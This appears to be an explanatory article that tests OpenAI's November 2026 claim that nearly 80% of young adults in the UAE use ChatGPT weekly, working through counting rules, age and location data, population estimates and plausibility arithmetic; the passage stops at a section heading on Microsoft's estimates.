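# OpenAI's statement that nearly 80% of young adults in the UAE use ChatGPT every week

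## What did OpenAI say, and in what setting?

In November 2026, at the ADIPEC energy conference in Abu Dhabi, Rod Solaimani of the American company OpenAI said that nearly 80% of residents of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT every week. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and does tasks in response to ordinary language, four years earlier, in November 2022. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users worldwide.

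Solaimani is OpenAI's head of policy and partnerships for the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia. Judging by his title, he deals with governments and large partners, and other people at the company count users. He already held a policy and partnerships post in 2025, when he was on a panel at GITEX, a technology show in Dubai, about Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in which OpenAI is a partner.

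Solaimani's exact words at ADIPEC are uncertain, as are the day and the session, so his statement can only be paraphrased. WAM, the UAE's state news agency, reported his views at some length on 4 November, the third day of the conference, but its report does not include the 80% figure or any other numbers on use. 24.ae ran the report as *"أوبن إيه آي": الإمارات نموذج عالمي في توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي* (roughly, "OpenAI: the UAE is a global model in the use of AI"). In it, Solaimani recalled that OpenAI's leaders and UAE officials began talking in 2023, when the pressing question was where the chips and electricity for AI would come from. He described OpenAI's mission as making AI available to as many people as possible. He argued that this takes a great deal of computing power, and therefore energy, which is why an AI company had business at a petroleum conference. He also spoke of giving employees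 in the UAE AI tools so that they could learn new skills.

To check the percentage, a reader needs to know how many users aged 18 to 34 OpenAI counted and how many UAE residents of that age it assumed there were. The reader also needs to know how OpenAI determines users' ages and where they live, and which dates the figure covers, since a week in term time and a week in August may give different results. It is uncertain whether OpenAI released any of this information at the time. Its Signals website offers downloadable country-level statistics on ChatGPT, and a table there of UAE users by age, with the population figures beside it, would answer most of the obvious questions. "Nearly 80%" could mean 79% or 76%, so a gap of a few points between this figure and another estimate would mean little.

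The phrase "every week" is also ambiguous. It ordinarily describes a habit, but technology companies usually count weekly active users, meaning accounts that used a product at least once in a seven-day period. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* uses a version of this measure. It counts users as active if they sent at least one message in the seven days before the start of a month, and it excludes people under 18. If Solaimani's figure comes from a similar count, as seems likely, it means that nearly 80% of young adults used ChatGPT at least once in a particular week. Some of them may not have used it the following week, when other people did, so the proportion who use it every week is probably lower.

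### The week in Abu Dhabi

ADIPEC, the Abu Dhabi International Petroleum Exhibition and Conference, ran from 2 to 5 November 2026. A newswire release, IT Business Net's *What Abu Dhabi Heard When Sam Altman Said One Word About Energy* (2026), gives 2,260 exhibiting companies and an expected 239,000 visitors. Worries about the Iran war and the growing use of AI in oil and gas operations dominated the discussions, according to *Energy security, AI and supply deals take centre stage* (Rahman, 2026).

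OpenAI had a prominent place in the programme. The opening ceremony consisted of a keynote, a signing, and then a speech by and interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The headline of the organiser's press release, dmg events' *HE Dr Sultan Al Jaber and Sam Altman highlight energy, AI* (2026), names Altman alongside Sultan Al Jaber, who runs ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. The editor-in-chief of The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, interviewed Altman. Altman told the conference that energy was the biggest challenge facing the industry, as Gnana (2026) reported in *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman*. He also called the UAE the most forward-looking country in the world on AI, according to WAM's *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ"أوبن إيه آي": الإمارات أكثر دول العالم تطلعاً للمستقبل* (2026).

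Altman also signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on the day the conference opened. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as ranging from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, met Altman and watched the signing, according to WAM's *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*.

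The energy agreement is a multi-year deal between OpenAI, ADNOC and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. ADNOC will build OpenAI's technology into its operations, Reuters' *Abu Dhabi’s ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI* (2026) reported on the day. The deal makes ADNOC the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's platform for coordinating AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision), according to MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026).

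The agreement with Abu Dhabi's government aims to cut the time official procedures take from days to minutes. A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began early in the year. The deals also appear to cover education, judging by the headline of The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Technical Review Middle East's *MENA enterprise AI adoption grows as OpenAI expands regional team* reports that OpenAI is exploring with Mubadala how AI could help investment teams monitor the fund's assets. It also lists the airline company Emirates Group and the bank Emirates NBD among the organisations OpenAI works with in the country.

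OpenAI's customers that week included a state oil company, a state investment fund and a government department. Solaimani gave the figure about the UAE's young adults the same week, in the context of those relationships.

### OpenAI's interest in the figure

A company selling to a government benefits from being able to tell officials that much of the population already uses its product. Staff who use ChatGPT at home need less training to use it at work, and may even ask for it. Farouk El Hamzawi, who heads OpenAI's business with organisations in the region, made this argument in September 2026 in Al Bayan's *«أوبن أيه آي»: دول الخليج تتبنى نهجاً يقوم على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). He said that millions of people use ChatGPT in their private lives and want the same abilities at work, which creates strong demand inside organisations and far less friction than ordinary business software meets.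 He added that the largest changes come when chief executives and boards join in. On his account, high personal use makes a sale easier, but senior leaders still have to approve it.

OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* uses aggregated ChatGPT data to argue that countries differ in how deeply they use AI and that many people use only a small part of what it can do. It also sets out ways for governments to partner with OpenAI to close the gap. A figure like 80% supports a slightly different pitch, that the host country is ahead. Officials who have spent years promoting AI are likely to welcome and repeat that message.

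Investors and advertisers, as well as governments, have reason to care about the figure. OpenAI signed the November agreements while seeking a very large funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors, as Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reported, and investors care how widely a product is used. In September the company extended its advertising service to the Middle East and North Africa, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توسع نطاق خدمة إعلانات «ChatGPT» لتشمل منطقة الشرق الأوسط* (2026). This is an inference, but a company that sells advertisements probably likes being able to say it reaches most of a country's young adults.

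The figure may still be true, even though OpenAI has an interest in publishing good news. OpenAI keeps the records of who sends messages to ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company can count those accounts directly, so OpenAI is the best informed source. A company with a popular product may also have plenty of good news that is true.

The more realistic worry is that OpenAI picked the country and age group with the most striking result. It operates in many countries and can divide its users by age however it likes, so the number may be accurate and still give a poor idea of how people in general use ChatGPT. The 18 to 34 age range leaves out older residents, who probably use ChatGPT less. A company also has some freedom in its counting rules, such as how to count one person with two accounts, and it has little reason to choose the rule that gives the lowest number.

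A number like this can also change meaning, without anyone intending to deceive, as it passes from the analysts who produced it to an executive, then to a reporter, and often from one language into another. With statistics about users, the detail most often lost is which group the percentage refers to.

### Reach and share of users

Solaimani's statement is about reach, the share of a population that uses a product. A different kind of number circulates in the same press and looks much like it. Similarweb, a company that estimates traffic to websites and apps, puts people aged 18 to 34 at 53% of ChatGPT's users, a figure that appeared in August 2026 in Al Bayan's *الشباب الأكثر استخداماً لـ«شات جي بي تي»* (2026). That is a share of users. Both calculations start from the number of users aged 18 to 34 and then divide it by different things:

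- reach = users aged 18 to 34 ÷ all residents aged 18 to 34
- share of users = users aged 18 to 34 ÷ users of all ages

The percentage of young adults who use ChatGPT can be very different from the percentage of ChatGPT users who are young adults. Suppose a country has 1 million residents, including 400,000 aged 18 to 34, and 320,000 of those young adults use ChatGPT in a given week. That is 80% of young adults. If 284,000 other residents also use it that week, there are 604,000 users in total, and 53% of them are young adults.

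If every count of users were a tenth as large, there would be 32,000 young users and 28,400 others. Young adults would still make up 53% of users, but reach among them would fall to 8%. The share stays the same because it depends only on the mix of ages among people who already use the product. Calculating reach from that share requires multiplying by the total number of users and dividing by the number of young residents. Similarweb's percentage comes with neither number for the UAE, and it describes ChatGPT's user base as a whole, so it can't be used as evidence for or against Solaimani's figure.

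This confusion has already affected reports of OpenAI's figures for the UAE. In November 2025, OpenAI's figures were that around 60% of people aged 18 to 24 and half of those aged 25 to 34 used ChatGPT every week, and Arabian Business reported them that way. *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*, in Middle East AI News, gave the first figure as 60 per cent of "users aged 18-24". Read literally, that means 60% of the young people who already use ChatGPT use it weekly. If only half of all 18-to-24-year-olds had ever used ChatGPT, that would be 30% of the age group.

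The 60% figure cannot be the share of ChatGPT's UAE users who are aged 18 to 24, which is a third way someone might read the same sentence. The sentence also gives a figure of 50% for people aged 25 to 34, so the two groups would add up to 110% of all users.

The 2025 figures therefore cannot both be shares of ChatGPT's users, and the wording in Arabian Business plainly makes them reach, meaning the share of each age group that uses ChatGPT. The natural reading of Solaimani's 2026 figure is as an update of these, because the age groups OpenAI used in 2025 together cover the same range of 18 to 34. His exact words remain uncertain, though, so nobody can quite rule out that he meant, or said, that 80% of ChatGPT's users in the UAE are aged 18 to 34. That claim would be much less remarkable, because it could be true even if hardly anyone in the country used ChatGPT.

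## How does OpenAI count a weekly user, and that user's age and country?

If Solaimani's figure describes reach, OpenAI must have counted the active accounts that it places in the UAE and in the 18 to 34 age group, and divided that count by an estimate of the number of UAE residents that age. How OpenAI did this is uncertain, but it has explained its methods for some other statistics in a 2025 research paper and in the notes to Signals, the series of usage data that it started publishing in early 2026.

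*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Everyone who wrote it belonged to OpenAI's economic research team except the Harvard economist David Deming. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly active users at the time, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A weekly active user is an account rather than a person, and most of the difficulties with the UAE figure come from treating the two as the same.

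### When an account is active

In its June 2026 report on adoption, OpenAI counts someone as a weekly user if they sent at least one message in the seven days before the count date. A count for 1 November would cover 25 to 31 October. A student who asked one question on 28 October would count the same as a programmer who sent 400 messages that week. Someone who only opened the app to reread an old conversation wouldn't count.

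Most companies report monthly users. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* calls OpenAI's preference for weekly users curious, and identifies only one other consumer product of that size with published weekly numbers, Apple's App Store. Weekly counts make ChatGPT look smaller, if anything, because everyone active in a given week was also active in the month around it. Comparing ChatGPT's weekly reach in the UAE with another app's monthly reach would therefore favor the other app.

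### Which products and people OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI offers ChatGPT to individuals on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and sells separate versions to companies, universities and schools. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only these four plans and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI cautions that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Its update for the first quarter of 2026 also lists education products among the exclusions.

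The 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues has similar limits. It covers only consumer accounts and leaves out people under 18 and people who used ChatGPT without logging in, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's June 2026 report also excludes people under 18, but doesn't mention logged-out users. OpenAI would have trouble placing a logged-out user in an age group, so it probably leaves these users out of any count by age.

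Excluding under-18s should not affect reach among people aged 18 to 34, since under-18s belong in neither the user count nor the population figure. The exclusion matters only when OpenAI has someone's age wrong.

OpenAI applies other exclusions when it samples messages to study what people use ChatGPT for. An early-2026 copy of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists them: users who opted out of having their messages train OpenAI's models, conversations that users deleted, and accounts that OpenAI banned or deactivated. A count of active accounts doesn't need the first two exclusions, because OpenAI can tell that someone sent a message without classifying it. If OpenAI did apply those two exclusions to the UAE count, that count would be too low.

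### How OpenAI knows a user's age

OpenAI relies mostly on users to report their own age. In the data dictionary for the first release of Signals, it describes its age groups as self-reported. The two youngest groups are 18 to 24 and 25 to 34. OpenAI excludes users who give an age under 18 or no age.

Dropping people with no stated age has little effect on a chart of who sends the most messages, provided that they resemble everyone else. But it can make an estimate of reach much too low, because those people are left out of the count of users while still being counted in the population. Suppose OpenAI arrived at 80% after dropping them, and a fifth of young users had never stated an age. OpenAI would then have counted only four fifths of its young users, and the true reach would be 100%.

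Hardly anything reaches 100% of a country's young adults, so probably either few young users in the UAE lack a stated age, OpenAI estimates the missing ages, or other errors inflate the 80%. OpenAI could estimate the missing ages by assuming that users with no stated age have the same mix of ages as the rest. If the people who decline to answer are mostly older, that assumption would count some of them as young adults and overstate reach among the young.

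OpenAI also estimates users' ages. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17, which switches on automatically when the company estimates that a user is under 18, according to Emarat Al Youm's *للمراهقين بين 13 و17 عاماً.. "أوبن إيه آي" تطلق نسخة مخصصة* (2026). The teen version only requires OpenAI to tell minors from adults, which is much easier than telling a user of 33 from one of 36.

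The age charts in Signals still include only users who reported their age. If a 16-year-old claims to be 20 but OpenAI has moved them to the teen version, it is unclear whether OpenAI removes the account from its counts of adults or keeps using the stated age.

### How OpenAI assigns a country

OpenAI infers a user's location from the IP address that comes with each request to ChatGPT. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and databases match ranges of these numbers to places. In the early-2026 copy of its methods page, OpenAI calls the location approximate and says it may be wrong for mobile networks, proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a person's traffic through a server somewhere else. The October 2026 version, *Download data and methodology* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), leaves such details to a data dictionary.

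An IP address indicates where a connection seems to be, not where the user lives. A tourist on hotel wifi in Dubai looks like a resident, and a resident spending the week with family in Kerala looks like someone in India. But a roaming phone often sends its data through its home network, so a visitor to the UAE with a British SIM card may appear to be in Britain.

Some people also send messages from two countries in the same week. Signals attaches a country to each request, but measuring reach requires one country for each person. OpenAI could count anyone who sent at least one message from the UAE, or it could assign people to the country where they sent the most messages. Under the first rule, a passenger who asks ChatGPT a question while changing planes in Dubai counts as a weekly user in the UAE. The choice would make little difference in most countries, but more in the UAE because it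 has a small population and one of the world's busiest airports.

### What the published data contain

None of OpenAI's published data series gives the number of ChatGPT users in the UAE, so nobody can recalculate the 80% figure from them. OpenAI's June 2026 report charts weekly active users by region, but only relative to their July 2023 level, so it shows growth but not the number of users.

Signals mostly measures messages. In the first release, every number was either a share of messages or a country's or US state's rank by messages per capita. Two places can have the same messages per capita even if very different shares of their people use ChatGPT. If 10 people in a town of 100 send 50 messages each, the town sends 500 messages and 10% of its people are users. If 50 people send 10 messages each, the total is still 500, but 50% are users.

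The age data are also about messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which introduced country-by-country statistics in August, shows how the share of messages from people aged 35 and over has changed in 111 countries. A national user total is available for India, where ChatGPT had passed 100 million weekly active users when OpenAI launched Signals, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. That was around 7% of the country's population of more than 1.4 billion.

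The early data were also imprecise for small countries, because OpenAI drew them from 100,000 messages a month worldwide. A country that sent 0.5% of the world's messages would have contributed about 500, and a share estimated from 500 messages can easily be wrong by four percentage points. OpenAI then added a little random noise to its totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody could use the published numbers to learn about a particular message.

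A count of active accounts can avoid these problems because OpenAI can count every account. If the UAE figure is wrong, a counting rule is a more likely cause than sampling error.

### Which of these rules apply to the UAE figure

All the rules above come from OpenAI's documents about its published series. Applying them to the UAE figure is an assumption, which is safer for some rules than for others.

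The seven-day rule is the safest assumption, since the figure is about weekly use. OpenAI also likely used self-reported ages. Its 2025 figures for the UAE covered people aged 18 to 24 and 25 to 34, the same two groups that are the youngest in Signals. The 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues seems to group ages differently, with 18 to 25 as its youngest adult group. The match with Signals suggests that the UAE figures use the same age records.

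OpenAI probably locates users by IP address too, mainly because the alternatives are poor. It could use payment details, but people on the free plan don't need to give any.

It is much less clear which plans the UAE figure covers. Signals leaves out enterprise and education accounts, but an executive describing how many people use ChatGPT has no obvious reason to do the same. However, employers and universities often create these accounts in bulk, so OpenAI may not know the users' ages, which would be a reason to exclude them.

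The population figure is the least known part of the calculation. For its per-capita rankings in the first release of Signals, OpenAI used the World Bank's 2023 estimates of each country's total population. Calculating reach among young adults requires the population by age, and the usual tables use five-year groups such as 15 to 19, so someone has to estimate how many people are 18 or 19. If OpenAI divided the number of users in 2026 by the number of residents in 2023, and the population grew in between, the result is too high.

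OpenAI has made similar statements about other countries without describing a method. In *Ending the capability overhang* (January 2026), OpenAI wrote that nearly every young adult in Germany used ChatGPT weekly. The wording may be loose, but when the number of accounts divided by the number of people is close to 100%, there is reason to suspect that some people were counted twice.

### Errors and their directions

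The table assumes that OpenAI counted individual plans only, took ages from users and took locations from IP addresses.

| Source of error | Effect on reported reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One person has several accounts | Too high | Each account active that week counts as a user |
| Several people share an account | Usually too low | The whole group counts as one user |
| Visitors use ChatGPT in the UAE | Too high | They add to the users but not to the residents |
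| Residents are abroad that week | Too low | Their messages seem to come from another country |
| Residents use a VPN server abroad | Too low | OpenAI places them in the server's country |
| People abroad use a VPN server in the UAE | Too high | OpenAI places them in the UAE |
| Users under 18 or over 34 state an age in the range | Too high | They count as young adults |
| Young adults state an age outside the range, or none | Too low | They drop out of the count |
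| OpenAI leaves out work and education accounts | Too low | People who use only those accounts go uncounted |
| OpenAI leaves out logged-out use | Too low | People who never log in go uncounted |
| The population figure is too small | Too high | OpenAI divides by too few people |

Counting a person with several accounts as several users is probably the most serious of the errors that raise the figure. A second free account comes with its own usage allowance, and many people have another email address to sign up with. A person is counted twice only if both accounts are active in the same week, though, so an account opened in 2023 and forgotten doesn't raise the figure.

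The effect of account sharing is harder to predict. A family might pay for one Plus subscription in the name of a 48-year-old parent and let two children at university use it. Neither child counts as a young adult user unless they also have their own account. If the subscription is in the name of a 26-year-old whose parents borrow it, OpenAI may count a young adult in a week when only the parents used ChatGPT.

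VPNs could push the figure in either direction. OpenAI doesn't operate in Iran, Russia or China, so people there who want ChatGPT have a reason to connect through another country. Some will choose a server in the UAE, but VPN companies offer servers in dozens of countries, and there is no good public estimate of how many people choose the UAE. UAE residents who use VPNs to connect through other countries pull the figure down.

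False ages probably raise the figure overall. Teenagers have a motive to claim to be adults, particularly now that minors get a separate version, and those who do may well choose an age just over 18. Adults have much less reason to lie, although a 30-year-old who enters a random year of birth will often fall outside the range.

Leaving out institutional accounts misses only the people who use no other account. An employee who has ChatGPT at work and a personal account at home still counts if the personal account was active that week. But the error may grow. The UAE was among the first partners in OpenAI's programme for bringing AI into national education systems, and the agreements that The National reported in November also covered government services and education. People who get a good account from an employer or university may stop using their own. A count of individual plans would then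 fall while real use stayed the same.

What should count as ChatGPT isn't always obvious. *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) describes the state oil company's adoption of a different OpenAI product, which manages AI agents. An engineer who works only with those agents uses OpenAI's technology every day, but arguably doesn't use ChatGPT.

### Two illustrations

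The following calculations illustrate how much two of these errors could affect a reported reach of 80%. The error sizes and populations are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates of the actual figures for the UAE.

Suppose OpenAI counts 80 active accounts for every 100 residents aged 18 to 34, but 10% of those accounts are second accounts or belong to visitors. Removing those 8 accounts leaves 72 residents who used ChatGPT, so true reach is 72%.

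**Illustration 2.** If OpenAI's population figure is too small, its percentage will be too high. Suppose OpenAI assumes there are 3.5 million residents aged 18 to 34, and 80% of them, or 2.8 million, are users. If the true population is 4 million, those users make up 70% of it.

If both errors occurred together, there would be 2.52 million real users in a population of 4 million, a reach of 63%. ChatGPT use would still be common among young adults in the UAE, but more than a third of them would not have used it that week, compared with about a fifth under the reported figure.

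Undercounting could offset some of this overcounting. In the first illustration, true reach would be 80% if another 8 of every 100 young residents had used ChatGPT that week only through a work or university account, or without logging in. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing the number of institutional accounts in the UAE and saying whether the 80% includes them. Even OpenAI would have trouble counting duplicates, because it can't always tell that two email addresses belong to one person.

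## How many people would 80% be, and how fast did the figure rise?

If 80% of the UAE's residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT weekly, that is between about 3.6 million and 4 million people. The range is wide because the newest population count and the most detailed age figures come from different organisations, which disagree about how many people live in the country.

### Counting residents aged 18 to 34

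The UAE's statistics authority, the Federal Competitiveness and Statistics Centre (FCSC), counted 12,063,953 residents at the end of 2025. *UAE population jumps nearly 30% to more than 12 million* (Al-Washahi, 2026) puts the increase since 2020 at 29.9%. The FCSC takes its count from official administrative records and includes everyone living within the country's borders at a given time (Ata, *UAE population tops 12 million*). Men make up 64% of the total. The FCSC last updated its dataset by age, *UAE Population Estimates by Gender, Age Group & Year* (2024), in September 2024, so it doesn't include the 2025 count.

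The United Nations publishes population figures by age in its World Population Prospects, last published in July 2024. Its UAE figures after 2023 are projections. Population Pyramids' *United Arab Emirates Population Pyramid* (2026) reproduces the projection of 11.57 million residents for 1 July 2026, which is about 4% below the FCSC's count from six months earlier. The UN has postponed its next edition from 2026 to 2027.

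The UN projects 4.30 million residents aged 20 to 34 and 508,510 aged 15 to 19. If two fifths of the younger group are 18 or 19, they add about 203,000. That makes 4.50 million residents aged 18 to 34, or 38.9% of all residents. If the same percentage applies to the larger FCSC count, the figure is 4.69 million.

Figures from the emirates suggest that the UN's age mix is about right, or slightly too old. In Abu Dhabi, 54% of residents were aged 25 to 44 in 2024, according to Statistics Centre – Abu Dhabi's *Abu Dhabi population in 2024 grows 7.5% to reach 4.14m* (2025). The UN projection for the whole country is 53%.

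Dubai's population is a little younger than the country's. Khalil (2026) reported in *%80.3 من سكان دبي في سن العمل* that the emirate's health authority put the number of residents aged 20 to 59 at 3.68 million at the end of 2025, of whom 1.22 million were 40 or over. That leaves 2.46 million aged 20 to 39, or 54% of the emirate, compared with 51% nationally in the UN projection. Regional figures offer a looser check. People aged 15 to 34 made up 38.2% of the Gulf states' population in 2024, according to their joint statistics centre, as Emarat Al Youm reported. The UN projection puts the UAE's share at 41.5%, and a higher share makes sense in a country with so many young foreign workers.

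The population also grew during 2026. Dubai had 4.82 million residents in late October, 241,300 more than in January, according to *241.3 ألف نسمة زيادة في عدد سكان دبي منذ بداية 2026* (Al-Sherbini, 2026). That is an increase of 5.3%. If the rest of the country grew at the same rate, which is uncertain, the UAE had about 12.7 million residents when Solaimani spoke.

| Population and age mix | All residents | Aged 18 to 34 | 80% of them |
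|---|---|---|---|
| UN projection for July 2026 | 11.57 million | 4.50 million | 3.60 million |
| FCSC count for end of 2025, UN age mix | 12.06 million | 4.69 million | 3.75 million |
| FCSC count for end of 2025, Dubai's younger age mix | 12.06 million | 4.90 million | 3.92 million |
| FCSC count plus growth at Dubai's 2026 rate, UN age mix | 12.70 million | 4.94 million | 3.95 million |

The second row is the best estimate because it uses an official count and needs the fewest assumptions. "Nearly 80%" could mean 76%, which would lower that row's estimate from 3.75 million users to 3.56 million.

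Using an outdated population figure would matter more than the choice between these rows. GLMM's *UAE*, a table from a research programme on Gulf migration, gives the FCSC's 2023 count as 10.68 million residents. With the UN's age mix, that would include 4.15 million young adults, and 80% of them would be 3.32 million. OpenAI used 2023 population figures in its first per-capita rankings. If it did the same here and counted 3.32 million users, it would have arrived at 80%, even though those users were only 71% of the young adults in the end-2025 count. Some international series give even lower populations. The urban and rural populations in Statistics Times' *Demographics of UAE* add up to 10.3 million for 2024, compared with the FCSC's 11.3 million for that year.

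Even official counts of one emirate can differ by a tenth. Dubai had about 3.86 million residents in 2024, according to health authority statistics in Ata's *Six in ten Dubai residents are under 35 as population surges*. Al Bayan's *31.7 % نمواً سكانياً في 5 سنوات.. دبي تحصد ثقة العالم* (2026) gives 4.58 million for the end of 2025 and a rise of about 332,000 over the year, which implies 4.25 million at the end of 2024. Much of the gap is probably due to a new census system that Dubai has since introduced, which Ahmed describes in *Dubai population jumps from 12,000 to 4.58 million in 144 years*.

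### Who the young adults are

Most UAE residents are foreign workers or their families. Dubai had 308,300 Emirati citizens at the end of 2025, under 7% of its population, according to Al Bayan. GLMM notes that the FCSC does not publish separate figures for citizens and foreigners for the whole country.

Migration skews the population toward working-age men. Among children under five, there are about as many boys as girls. Among residents aged 30 to 34, the UN projection has 1.28 million men and 528,000 women, or 2.4 men for every woman. This is also the country's largest five-year age group, three and a half times the size of the group aged 15 to 19. Only 1.8% of residents are 65 or older.

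People aged 30 to 34 therefore make up 40% of the UAE's young adults, and those aged 18 to 24 only about 25%. Their median age is 28 or 29, and two in three are men. Most are old enough to have finished their studies, so the 80% figure is not mainly about university students.

Men outnumber women among 18- to 34-year-olds in the UAE, and many of the men do manual work. Even if every woman in this age group used ChatGPT weekly, about 70% of the men would also have to use it weekly for the total to reach 80%.

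### A test on manual workers

Construction labourers, cleaners and warehouse workers are among the people least likely to use a chatbot, because their jobs don't involve writing emails or reports. The larger their share of young adults, the higher use among everyone else would have to be for the overall figure to reach nearly 80%.

The only official figure that helps here covers Abu Dhabi alone, where 55.2% of the labour force was blue-collar in 2024, according to Statistics Centre – Abu Dhabi. The centre's *Abu Dhabi Population Trends 2024* gives a labour force of 2.76 million, so about 1.52 million people were manual workers, or 37% of all residents. That percentage is probably too low for young adults, because the total includes children. As a share of residents aged 15 to 64, who made up 84% of the population, the figure is 44%. If every young adult had a job, and manual work was as common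 among them as in the labour force generally, the share would be 55%.

The middle figure, 44%, is the most reasonable for people aged 18 to 34, though it could easily be off by several points either way. Students lower the share of manual workers among the young, but construction companies may prefer to hire younger men, which would raise it. Applying Abu Dhabi's share to the whole country adds more uncertainty. Dubai may have relatively more office and shop workers, but 72% of its residents aged 20 to 59 are men, which suggests it employs a great many manual workers too.

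Reach in the whole age group is a weighted average:

manual workers' share × their reach + everyone else's share × everyone else's reach = 80%

If no manual workers used ChatGPT, 143% of everyone else (80 ÷ 0.56) would have to use it to reach 80% overall, which is impossible. The table gives the results for all three shares.

| Manual workers' share of young adults | Lowest possible reach among them | Reach needed among everyone else if 60% of manual workers use ChatGPT | Reach needed among everyone else if 70% do |
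|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 46% | 92% | 86% |
| 44% | 55% | 96% | 88% |
| 55% | 64% | Impossible | 92% |

On the middle estimate, at least 55% of young manual workers would have to use ChatGPT in a given week for OpenAI's figure to hold, even if all other young adults used it. If a more realistic 90% of the others used it, 67% of manual workers would have to use it.

That isn't impossible. ChatGPT has a free plan, one message a week is enough to count, and a man who doesn't read English has good reason to ask it to translate a notice from his employer. He can also speak to the app instead of typing. But when OpenAI launched Signals in early 2026, only around 7% of people in India, where many of these workers come from, used ChatGPT weekly. That percentage includes children and old people, and use has probably grown since, but it is far below 55%.

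The result also depends heavily on the 80% being exact. If duplicate accounts, visitors or an old population figure have inflated it and the true figure is 70%, the minimum among manual workers falls from 55% to 32%. Some inflation seems more likely than two thirds of the country's young labourers using ChatGPT every week. But there is little evidence on manual workers, and good data on their phone use could change that judgment.

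### OpenAI's figures from November 2025

OpenAI's earlier figures, around 60% of people aged 18 to 24 and half of those aged 25 to 34, come from an announcement that business customers could store their data in the UAE. According to the announcement, which Mid-East.info published as *OpenAI expands data residency to the United Arab Emirates*, OpenAI's user base in the country had tripled in a year.

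Dayanand, in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI has announced a new feature for UAE business users*, correctly reported these figures as percentages of people in each age group. The UN's 2026 projection puts the number of residents aged 18 to 24 at about 1.15 million, and 60% of them is about 690,000 people. Middle East AI News mistakenly reported the figure as 60% of users that age. That would measure how often existing users come back, so it couldn't be converted into a number of people this way or subtracted from Solaimani's 80% to find how much reach had grown.

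Comparing the two years requires a single figure for 2025. If the younger group is 30% of all young adults, the combined reach is:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%

UN age data put the younger group's weight nearer 25%, which gives 52.5%, so the exact weight makes little difference. The result matches Similarweb's 53% share of users, published in Al Bayan, only by coincidence.

### A rise of 27 points

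The share of young adults using ChatGPT every week therefore seems to have risen from about 53% to nearly 80% in a year. The number of young weekly users rose from about 2.3 million to 3.75 million, or by around 60%, based on the FCSC's latest year-end population count at each date and the UN's age breakdown.

Growth would have been much faster the year before. If the number of young users tripled along with the whole user base, ChatGPT probably reached just under 20% of young adults in late 2024. This is a rough guess, since OpenAI didn't say whether its "user base" meant weekly users, and young people may have started earlier than others. A slowdown after 2025 would be unsurprising in any case, because a share of 53% can't triple.

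The 27-point rise is less exact than it looks because the figures are rounded. "Around 60%" could be 57% or 63%, "half" could be 47% or 53%, and "nearly 80%" could be about 76% to 79%. The rise could be as small as 20 points or as large as 30.

The comparison also holds only if OpenAI counted the same way both times. It must have included the same ChatGPT plans, treated people with no stated age the same way, and used the same rule for deciding who is in the UAE. A change in any of these could move the figure by several points even if people's habits stayed the same. For example, if OpenAI began estimating missing ages in 2026, it would count young users it had left out in 2025. The season is the same, since OpenAI gave both figures in November, although the weeks they cover are uncertain.

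To measure the rise accurately, OpenAI would also have to update the population figure. The FCSC's count grew by 7% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. If OpenAI used the 2024 count both times, the 80% should be about 75%, and the rise would shrink to 22 points.

People moved in and out of the UAE while the figure rose. Dubai lost 61,000 residents at the height of the Iran war, then more than made up the loss (Christou, 2026, *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war*). Those who left were little more than 1% of the emirate's population, too few to explain much of a 27-point rise. Ordinary turnover probably matters more. If a labourer who never used ChatGPT goes home and an accountant who already used it in Manila takes a job in Dubai, the share of people in the UAE who use it rises, although neither has changed their habits.

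The rise is also hardest to explain among manual workers. With manual workers making up 44% of young adults, the 2025 figure of 53% could have been true even if none of them used ChatGPT, provided that 95% of other young adults did. More plausibly, about 80% of the others and about 19% of manual workers used it. For the overall figure to reach 80% a year later, the share of manual workers using ChatGPT would have had to nearly triple, from 19% to at least 55%, even if all other young adults used it.

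## Do independent measurements fit the figure?

There seems to be no independent estimate of how many UAE residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT in a given week, which is what a direct test of the 80% would require. Microsoft publishes the closest measure, an estimate of the share of each country's working-age population that uses generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request). Its latest estimate for the UAE is 73.3%. OpenAI's figure is compatible with that, but the agreement supports it less than it might appear to, because Microsoft's method is least reliable for manual workers, the group that makes 80% hard to believe.

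### Microsoft's four estimates

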